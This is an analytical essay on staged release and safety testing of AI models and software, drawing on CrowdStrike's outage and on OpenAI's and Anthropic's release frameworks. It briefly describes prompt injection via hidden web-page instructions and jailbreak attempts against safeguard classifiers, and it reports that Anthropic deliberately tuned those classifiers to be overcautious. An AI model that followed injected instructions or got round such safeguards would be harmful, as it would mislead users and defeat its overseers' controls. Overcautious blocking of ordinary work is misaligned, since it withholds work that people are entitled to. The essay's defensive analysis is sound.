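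CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensor. CrowdStrike tested each new version of the sensor automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, consisted of files that gave the existing sensor new attack behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike wanted to send these files out quickly and regarded them as configuration data, not code. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it out without a staged rollout. Customers who chose to run an older sensor still received these files without delay.

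The fault had been in the sensor since February 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That month's version introduced a template for detecting attacks. The template's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early content file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

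On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of detection rules in one update, and one rule checked the 21st field for a specific value. The Content Validator approved the rule because it was also designed to expect 21 values from the sensor. When the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for trusting the update. The template had passed a stress test in March, the Content Validator had approved the new rules, and four earlier sets of rules had worked as expected. But the stress test and the earlier rules had all used the wildcard, so they were no evidence of what would happen without it. All 12 fixed cases in the automated tests used the wildcard too.

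CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had reached 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to companies that run critical services, including airlines. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the sensors to be back online.

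A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update, because the file crashed computers soon after they received it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million affected computers and waited for the results, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Testing the file on its own staff's Windows computers would probably have been enough to catch the fault.

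CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with something other than a wildcard. It now tests every new set of rules instead of relying on the first test of each template. New rules go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits at each stage to collect data and can withdraw the rules at any point. Customers also gained more control over where and when they receive content updates.

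With a staged release, customers in the later groups wait longer for protection against a new attack. An AI developer faces a similar tradeoff when someone finds a way around a model's safeguards. Releasing a fix to everyone at once closes the gap fastest, but it also exposes everyone to any fault in the fix.

CrowdStrike had chosen a lighter release process for the update because of its file type. The update contained no new code, but it made existing code do something it had never done before. New tools or a new system prompt can likewise make an AI model do new things without any change to its weights, so a rule that exempts such updates from testing could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

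### What a trial without failures can show

CrowdStrike's fault affected nearly every machine, so even a tiny trial would have revealed it. Rarer faults need larger trials. If a fault occurs in a share p of uses, the chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a trial of 10,000 uses, this gives:

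| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 uses | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 uses | 1% |

The same formula shows what a developer can conclude from a trial with no failures. It asks how high p could be before a clean trial would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

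p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million uses without a failure.

The calculation holds only if somebody notices every failure. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, 10,000 uses provide as much evidence as 1,000 fully monitored uses, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. People notice a crash within minutes, but a company may not learn for months that someone used its model to plan a crime.

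It also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble later ones. For misuse, the number of people often matters more than the number of uses, because most people will never try it. If 50 organisations send a model 10,000 requests and none of them misuses it, the developer has 50 observations of how organisations behave. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 6 percent of similar organisations could be willing to misuse the model. The trial gives no limit for people unlike those the developer selected.

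### Deep research and Gemini 4 Carbon

OpenAI's deep research tool searches the web over many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI released it in early February 2025 to subscribers on ChatGPT Pro, then its most expensive individual plan, and extended it to other paying users about three weeks later. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI used the time before the wider release for further human probing and automated testing of selected risks. OpenAI also monitored the tool for abuse after launch.

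OpenAI did the extra work because its own testing had shown ways to improve its test methods. The main new protections were already in place when Pro users got access. One was training the model to resist prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions that the model then follows. Across five kinds of text attack, successes fell from 30 in 986 attempts to one. The first stage therefore mainly gave OpenAI's testers more time to finish while fewer people were exposed.

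These results also illustrate the 3/n rule. After the new training, an attack meant to make the model answer "hacked" failed all 197 times. The true success rate could still have been about 1.5 percent, even for attacks of that kind. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its tests.

Google also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users at first. Access was still limited on 28 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon. Google had opened Argon to everyone 15 days earlier, after a 13-day limited trial. A jump of that size is a good reason to start with a limited group, but outsiders cannot tell from a ranking what Google monitored during the trial, what it learned, or whether it changed anything as a result. Early access for benchmarking firms and business customers can also serve as publicity, so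 a limited preview is not necessarily a safety measure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave more detail about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It released the model internally first, and widespread use by staff began on 24 February 2026. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model's alignment before allowing this use, because it worried that the model might damage the company's systems.

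In early April Anthropic released the model to a limited group under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic restricted the release by choice and stated that its safety policy had not required it, whereas OpenAI later limited GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

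The purpose was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. This is useful evidence about the model's strengths and errors in real work, and it would have been hard to get from a benchmark.

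The preview was much less informative about misuse. Anthropic had chosen the users for their defensive work, so the preview could show how much skilled defenders gained from the model, but the people most likely to attack the safeguards had no access to it. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, relied on models that were already generally available, as did its threat intelligence.

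A few members of a private online forum accessed Mythos without authorization on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic was investigating whether they had entered through an outside supplier's systems. Each new partner or supplier is another possible way in, so a restricted preview becomes harder to secure as it grows.

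On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

### The split between Fable and Mythos

One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the release, which came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

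The main change before the wider release was the addition of new classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious and expected them to intervene in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also began keeping records of all use for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

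Anthropic's statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile. The company had been working on the safeguards for months and had doubled the staff on them in the month before launch, so the first statement may have been cautious or out of date. Outsiders cannot tell what test result, if any, changed Anthropic's judgement that week.

The model had also changed. Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks, so the organisations in the preview had spent two months with a slightly weaker model than the one Anthropic released. Frequent updates make this a general problem for staged release. If a developer replaces the model between stages, evidence from the first stage applies to the new model only as far as the two are alike.

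Anthropic tested the new safeguards directly through an external bug bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a model's forbidden abilities across the board) in more than 1,000 hours. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at one per 333 hours. Real attackers improve with practice and share what they learn, so the true limit is less reassuring. Users could also spend far longer trying than the bounty's participants did. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour on it, they would put in 10,000 hours, about ten times as many as the bounty. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

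Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the researchers' method gave no access to the model's special abilities, because every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already objected to recalling a model over such a narrow finding.

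Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but the comparison with weaker models is a good argument, and other researchers could repeat the comparison. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that both models were back on 1 July. Anthropic had not blocked this method despite thousands of hours of testing before launch, and wider access brought it to light within days.

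The two-track arrangement has continued. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that by version 5.2, in November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for the less restricted model through regular verification programmes. The cybersecurity programme also covers future models. If an organisation's approval carries over automatically, the organisation can receive a considerably stronger model without anyone deciding again whether it should have one. Mythos's score on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills, rose from 61.7 percent in version 5.1 to 76.3 percent in version 5.2.

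Fable relies on classifiers to restrict the same underlying model, so updates also make classifier failures more dangerous. Even if the classifiers miss one dangerous request in 100 both before and after an update, the answers that get through afterward are more useful to an attacker. A trial that measures only how often the classifiers fail would not detect this added risk.

### Attackers, rare misuse and permanent harm

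A canary release works well for software partly because a computer behaves the same whether or not it is in the first group to get an update. But someone who plans to misuse a model can wait until the developer opens it to everyone, when their requests will be harder to pick out among millions of others. If no misuse is seen during a restricted preview, the model may be hard to misuse, or it may just be that nobody dangerous has tried.

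Developers choose early users because they are trustworthy, which makes the trial safer but less informative. Red-teamers can imitate attackers, so they give better evidence on misuse than ordinary early users do. But they have limited time and may not think of everything that thousands of strangers would.

Even a random group of early users would probably contain no one dangerous. If one user in a million has the skill and intention to cause severe harm, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. The trial would reveal the misuse only if that person acted during it and the developer noticed.

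Rarity matters less when each failure does little damage. In Google's example, reducing the canary's share of traffic reduces the harm in proportion, and engineers can tolerate some failed requests in exchange for information. This reasoning fails if a single failure could cause most of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full release carries a 2 percent chance of disaster each month, and that the chance is proportional to the number of users. Limiting release to 5 percent of users for a month would reduce that month's risk to 0.1 percent. But the month would almost certainly pass without incident whether or not the model was dangerous, so the developer would learn almost nothing. After full release, the risk would rise to 2 percent a month unless someone had used the time to reduce it.

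CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes and still faced days of repairs, though most of the damage was temporary. An attacker keeps what they learned from a model even after the developer withdraws it.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers and train away its refusals, and the classifiers on the developer's servers don't cover those copies. A developer can still offer access through its own servers first and publish the weights later, but the evidence required before publishing them should be much stronger than for a model it can switch off.

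### What staging can still do

Staged release is still useful because many failures are common enough for a small trial to reveal, including crashes, broken tools, classifiers that block too much ordinary work, and changes in behaviour that affect one conversation in a hundred. A trial of 300 conversations has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a problem that occurs in 1 percent of them. As the GPT-4o trial shows, someone must also be looking for the right problems, but that is easier to arrange than a trial with enough attackers.

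Staged release also gives defenders time to fix flaws, which was the main purpose of the Mythos preview. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If defenders fix a flaw before then, those models cannot help anyone exploit it on an up-to-date system.

The value of the time depends on how fast defenders can use it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for 75 of them (14 percent). Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some patches that maintainers issued without announcing them. But maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Once a patch was released, users still had to install it.

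Organisations that repair their own code fixed vulnerabilities faster. Businesses using Anthropic's security product with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteer maintainers would therefore benefit more from a preview that came with people to review and write patches than from a longer preview. Anthropic had pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, and by June it was discussing with outside groups how to expand that work substantially.

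The preview lasted about nine weeks before Fable's release, less than the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for fixing a flaw before they publish it. That would have been a poor head start for defenders if the public had received the unrestricted model. But Fable's classifiers block most of its hacking ability, so defenders keep some of their advantage as long as the classifiers work and no other developer releases a comparable model without them.

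## OpenAI's automated tests for each release and deeper reviews for some

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI runs automated tests on every release the framework covers, and human experts examine only some of those releases. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up.

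Reserving deeper reviews for some releases is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI may need test results to know whether the framework covers an update. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability in one release, they will probably miss it in the next.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability that could lead to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. At High, a model makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. At Critical, it makes a new kind of threat possible, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous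 as the worst known ones. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI's lightweight evaluations, which it calls "scalable evaluations", are automated tests of proxies for a capability threshold, such as whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold score for each test in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, although it also considers other evidence, including how sound the test is.

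A "deep dive" gathers more evidence on whether the automated results are right. It can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators. A model that goes through both the automated tests and a deep dive gets something close to a full assessment.

In its automated tests, OpenAI tries to elicit as much from the model as a capable attacker could, but it treats the results as only a lower bound on the model's ability.

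### The Safety Advisory Group's three options

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a deep dive.

The first models released under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported that the group reviewed their results and took the second option, finding both models below High in all three areas.

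Suppose one of the biology tests had an indicative threshold of 70 percent (an invented figure). If o3 had scored 85 percent, the group could have accepted the result and called for safeguards, or asked for a deep dive to find out whether the model's answers would help a novice in a laboratory. If o3 had scored 68 percent, the group could still have asked for a deep dive, but the framework would not have required one, just as it would not have for a much lower score.

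OpenAI sought more evidence on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level.

The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation, though the company's board can reverse the decision. It is also somewhat unclear who now does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

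### Why a failed test can be more informative than a passed one

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework states that some of the automated tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not necessarily mean the model has reached it.

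A model "passes" one of these tests by succeeding at the dangerous task, so a pass is the worrying result. The tests cover skills that a model would need to be dangerous, but those skills alone would not make it dangerous. Failing is therefore evidence that a model is not dangerous, but passing does not prove that it is.

Suppose one model in ten is above a threshold, and models above it pass a test 98 percent of the time, while models below it pass 40 percent of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that a model is above the threshold from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent, while passing raises it only to about 21 percent.

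A fail is strong evidence that a model is below the threshold only if the testers got it to do its best. If poor elicitation meant that models above the threshold passed only 70 percent of the time, a fail would leave about a 5 percent chance that the model is above it, instead of 0.4 percent. OpenAI itself views test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a reason for caution when it uses a fail to clear a model.

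These tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer show that a model is below a capability threshold, so OpenAI has to gather better evidence or assume the model has crossed it. OpenAI has sometimes made that assumption because it could not show otherwise. This policy is cautious, and it can also require little extra work for later updates because OpenAI can often reuse the safeguards it has already built.

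### Which updates the framework covers

The framework applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. (A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a release and the evidence that they work.) OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only employees will use it
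- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer fit
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Under the third example, a powerful new tool can bring a model under OpenAI's framework even if its weights stay the same. This avoids the mistake CrowdStrike made when it treated an update more lightly because of its file type.

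The fourth example is circular. The framework requires automated tests only for releases it covers, and it covers an incremental update if the update's capability has risen unexpectedly. But OpenAI needs some kind of test to find out whether capability has risen. If the company skips testing because it expects a small change, it may never learn that the change was larger.

OpenAI could avoid this problem by running a short screening test on every update, whatever it expected to find. It may already do so, because developers routinely measure new models on general benchmarks. But a general benchmark can miss a gain in one dangerous field. A better screen would include some questions from each of the three areas and compare the results with a fixed baseline. The framework does not require such a screen or specify a reference model for judging an increase. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear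 cases, but only after someone has noticed that they are unclear.

The word "unexpectedly" in the fourth example is also a problem. If OpenAI trains an update specifically to be better at finding software flaws, it expects a large improvement in that skill, so the fourth example alone would leave the update out. The general rule should still cover the update if it could plausibly reach a threshold, which makes the rule the safer guide.

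A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing an earlier model (quantizing means storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run). If OpenAI had found the earlier model to be below High, it presumes that the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

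This is sensible for quantization, which rarely makes a model more capable, and for simple distillation, since the smaller model is usually weaker than the one it learned from. It is harder to justify for fine-tuning, which can make a model more capable. The footnote is about safety measures, so it does not expressly exempt a model from testing. But if OpenAI never tests the model, it is less likely to find a reason to believe the presumption is wrong.

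The footnote also leaves open what happens over several updates. Suppose OpenAI tests model A and finds it below High, fine-tunes A to make B, and fine-tunes B to make C. On a strict reading, the presumption covers B but not C, because OpenAI presumed rather than determined that B was below High. On a looser reading, it covers C and every later model in the chain, so the baseline would move with each update without a measurement at each step. OpenAI could prevent this by limiting the presumption to models made directly from one it had tested.

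By late 2026, the footnote applied to fewer of the capabilities of OpenAI's leading models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Sol's self-improvement ability was still below High.

Critical is the highest level, so neither model can cross another cybersecurity threshold, however much an update improves its hacking. OpenAI would need another way to notice that the old safeguards were no longer strong enough, such as testing them again with the stronger model.

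### GPT-4.1 and the shorter testing times

OpenAI's use of the word "frontier" caused a dispute the same week it published version 2. On 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 came out, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually comes with its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). A month later, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had also argued that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images or sound) or ways of interacting with it.

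But GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o at some tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. Programming skill is also useful for hacking, so a gain that large would have been a good reason to run the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's best defence is that GPT-4o was the wrong model to compare GPT-4.1 with. If the company had already assessed a model stronger than GPT-4.1 and found it below High, GPT-4.1 should be below High too, however far it was ahead of GPT-4o. This argument works only if the other model was stronger in every dangerous area, which a system card could have shown. Without one, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities and not published the results, or had not tested it at all.

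Outsiders did test GPT-4.1's safeguards. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding problems. Other results were mixed. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than GPT-4o-mini and o3. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people. These tests measured how readily the model would help with misuse, but not whether it was capable of causing severe harm.

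Releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card did not clearly break OpenAI's promise to publish its findings with each "frontier model release". But OpenAI decides which models are frontier models, so it has a lot of discretion over when the promise applies. It has since been more open. For example, its *Safety* page lists an October 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Three days before the GPT-4.1 release, the Financial Times reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving testers much less time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the change as from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares six months for GPT-4 with sometimes less than a week for new models, and quotes a current tester who calls the change "reckless". According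 to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times also reported that testing had become less thorough.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. This is a fair answer for automated tests, but not for laboratory studies or expert red-teaming. OpenAI may have lost little if it shortened testing by automating manual work, but if it dropped deep dives to save time, it lost its main check on the automated tests. It is unclear from Heidecke's reply which happened.

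At least one outside group had longer to test a model in late 2026. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities but no distinct jump. It also found a problem with the model's safeguards, which a test of capability alone would have missed. An early version, tested without the separate classifiers that normally guard it, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

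### The planned third version

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework. In August the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But no new version appears among the safety posts OpenAI published between 7 October and 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the same three areas and two thresholds.

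OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), suggests what the revision might add. It describes automated monitoring of models during training and testing, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in all models at least as capable as Sol. This rule avoids some of the circularity in the framework because an update to a model at that level is monitored whether or not anyone expects it to be more capable. But monitoring can only detect what a model does while OpenAI is watching, not what a malicious user could get it to do later.

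### How often the suite might miss a crossing

OpenAI aims for tests with high precision, meaning that most of their alarms are real, and high recall, meaning that they catch most crossings of a threshold. The framework gives no figures for either, but an invented example shows why recall matters when releases are frequent. Suppose a company releases 20 models a year, each with a 5 percent chance of crossing a new threshold, and that its automated suite catches 90 percent of crossings. The expected number of missed crossings per year is

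20 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.1

This is one miss every ten years on average. The table shows how the result changes with the share of crossings the suite catches, assuming releases are independent.

| Crossings caught | Expected misses per year | Chance of at least one miss in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 39% |
| 70% | 0.3 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 92% |

Exempting minor updates from testing adds to the expected misses. Suppose that 5 of the 20 releases are minor updates that get no tests, and that each has only a 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold. They would add 0.05 expected misses a year, while the 15 tested releases contribute 0.075. The exempt updates would account for 40 percent of expected misses, even though each is much less likely than a tested release to cross a threshold.

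The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but a test suite often misses an ability because none of its questions cover it. Later models usually keep the ability, so if the company reuses the suite, it will miss the ability again.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the company then releases nine updates that all keep the dangerous ability. If the automated test suite had an independent 90 percent chance of catching the ability at each release, an average of 0.11 dangerous releases would go out before the company found the problem. If the 10 percent miss rate came entirely from gaps in the suite, the suite would have a 10 percent chance of missing all ten releases, for an average of one dangerous release. The expected number of new misses per year would still be 0.1, but the average number of dangerous releases would be about nine times higher. Real suites probably fall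 between these cases because some misses come from chance. Reusing a suite can also make matters worse because suites go stale.

A deep dive can stop the automated suite from repeatedly missing the same problem because experts can ask questions that the suite doesn't contain. If experts examined every fifth release and always found the problem, no more than four dangerous releases in a row could get through. But they would have to examine some models with low scores. If the Safety Advisory Group requests deep dives only after high scores, it will learn how often the suite raises false alarms but almost nothing about the dangers the suite misses.

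The company cannot easily learn the suite's miss rate from experience either. To be 95 percent confident that the suite catches at least 90 percent of crossings, the company would need to see it catch about 29 in a row, which would take about 29 years at one crossing a year. It would be faster to train test models, under tight security, to have a particular dangerous skill and check whether the suite detects it.

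OpenAI's framework mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, but sets no interval for them. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for one when it needs more evidence, but it has little reason to ask when a score is reassuring.

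## Compute and calendar triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework sets no interval for deeper reviews, but from 2023 Anthropic promised to repeat its full assessment after a set rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) or a set number of months. Google DeepMind announced a similar aim in 2024. Both companies have since dropped their compute figures. Anthropic now reports on its models together every three to six months, and analyses a new model separately if it considers the model significantly more capable than earlier ones.

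A numerical trigger stops a company from skipping an assessment just because it expects an update to be minor. But the company must be able to measure the update, and effective compute became a poorer measure as developers did more of their training after pretraining.

### From three months to six

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and similar methods. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy also called for a sixfold buffer, which was meant to ensure that the tests gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute below a capability threshold. A model that only just passed would therefore still have been a factor of 1.5 (6/4)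 below the threshold when a fourfold rise triggered the next tests.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and listed several lapses. Staff finished the latest tests three days after the three-month limit because they had used the time to improve elicitation. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, which it had no reliable way to predict. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

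The missing techniques matter more than the three days, because a model tested without step-by-step reasoning can look much weaker than it is. Both lapses suggest that evaluators were short of time. Anthropic found that the three-month interval led its teams to test often rather than more thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months in the second version of the policy, in October 2024.

The second version also had a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed the full one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a full assessment was necessary if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

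- On automated tests in dangerous subjects, the model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

This was the kind of screening test that OpenAI's framework lacks, and it used a fixed baseline, so small updates added up until they reached the limit. If Anthropic could not show in the full assessment that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. However, the policy said only that testing should "ideally" finish within about a month of the trigger, so seven months could pass between one set of results and the next.

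### Estimating effective compute

Version 2.2 defined a rise of K in effective compute as an improvement equal to training the baseline model with K times as much computation. To estimate K, a developer can test models of the same design trained with different amounts of compute, and see how quickly their scores rise. If the score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new model scores d points above the baseline model, then

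K = 10^(d/s)

Suppose s is 10 points (an invented figure). A new model that scores 6 points higher has a K of 10^0.6, or about 4, so it needs a full assessment. The developer may have used four times as much compute, or twice as much with an algorithm twice as efficient.

Small errors in the score become large errors in K. If the 6-point rise has a standard error of 2.5 points, one standard error either way gives a range from a 2.2-fold to a 7.1-fold rise. K also depends on the estimate of s. If s is really 12 points, the same 6-point rise is only 3.2-fold, and the update does not trigger the full assessment.

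Choosing the tests is also difficult. Anthropic planned to weight and combine datasets on subjects relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. An update that improved greatly in one subject could fall below the trigger if the others changed little. Anthropic expected that it might replace the whole method, which it called an open research question.

### Why reasoning training weakened the measure

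Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining. Reasoning training, which comes later, is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It can greatly improve a model's mathematics and programming without a new pretraining run.

If reasoning training adds 15 points to the score in the earlier example, that is equivalent to a 32-fold rise in effective compute (10^1.5) when measured on the finished model, but no rise when measured at the end of pretraining. The policy's main text referred to performance on automated tests, which supports measuring the finished model, but the footnote defined the measure using a pretrained model.

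Reasoning models also have no single score. They usually do better when they can think for longer, so the same weights might score 60 percent with a short time limit and 70 percent with a long one. By the formula, the two settings differ tenfold in effective compute, even with no further training. To compare versions, a developer would have to fix the time limit, but attackers could choose a longer one.

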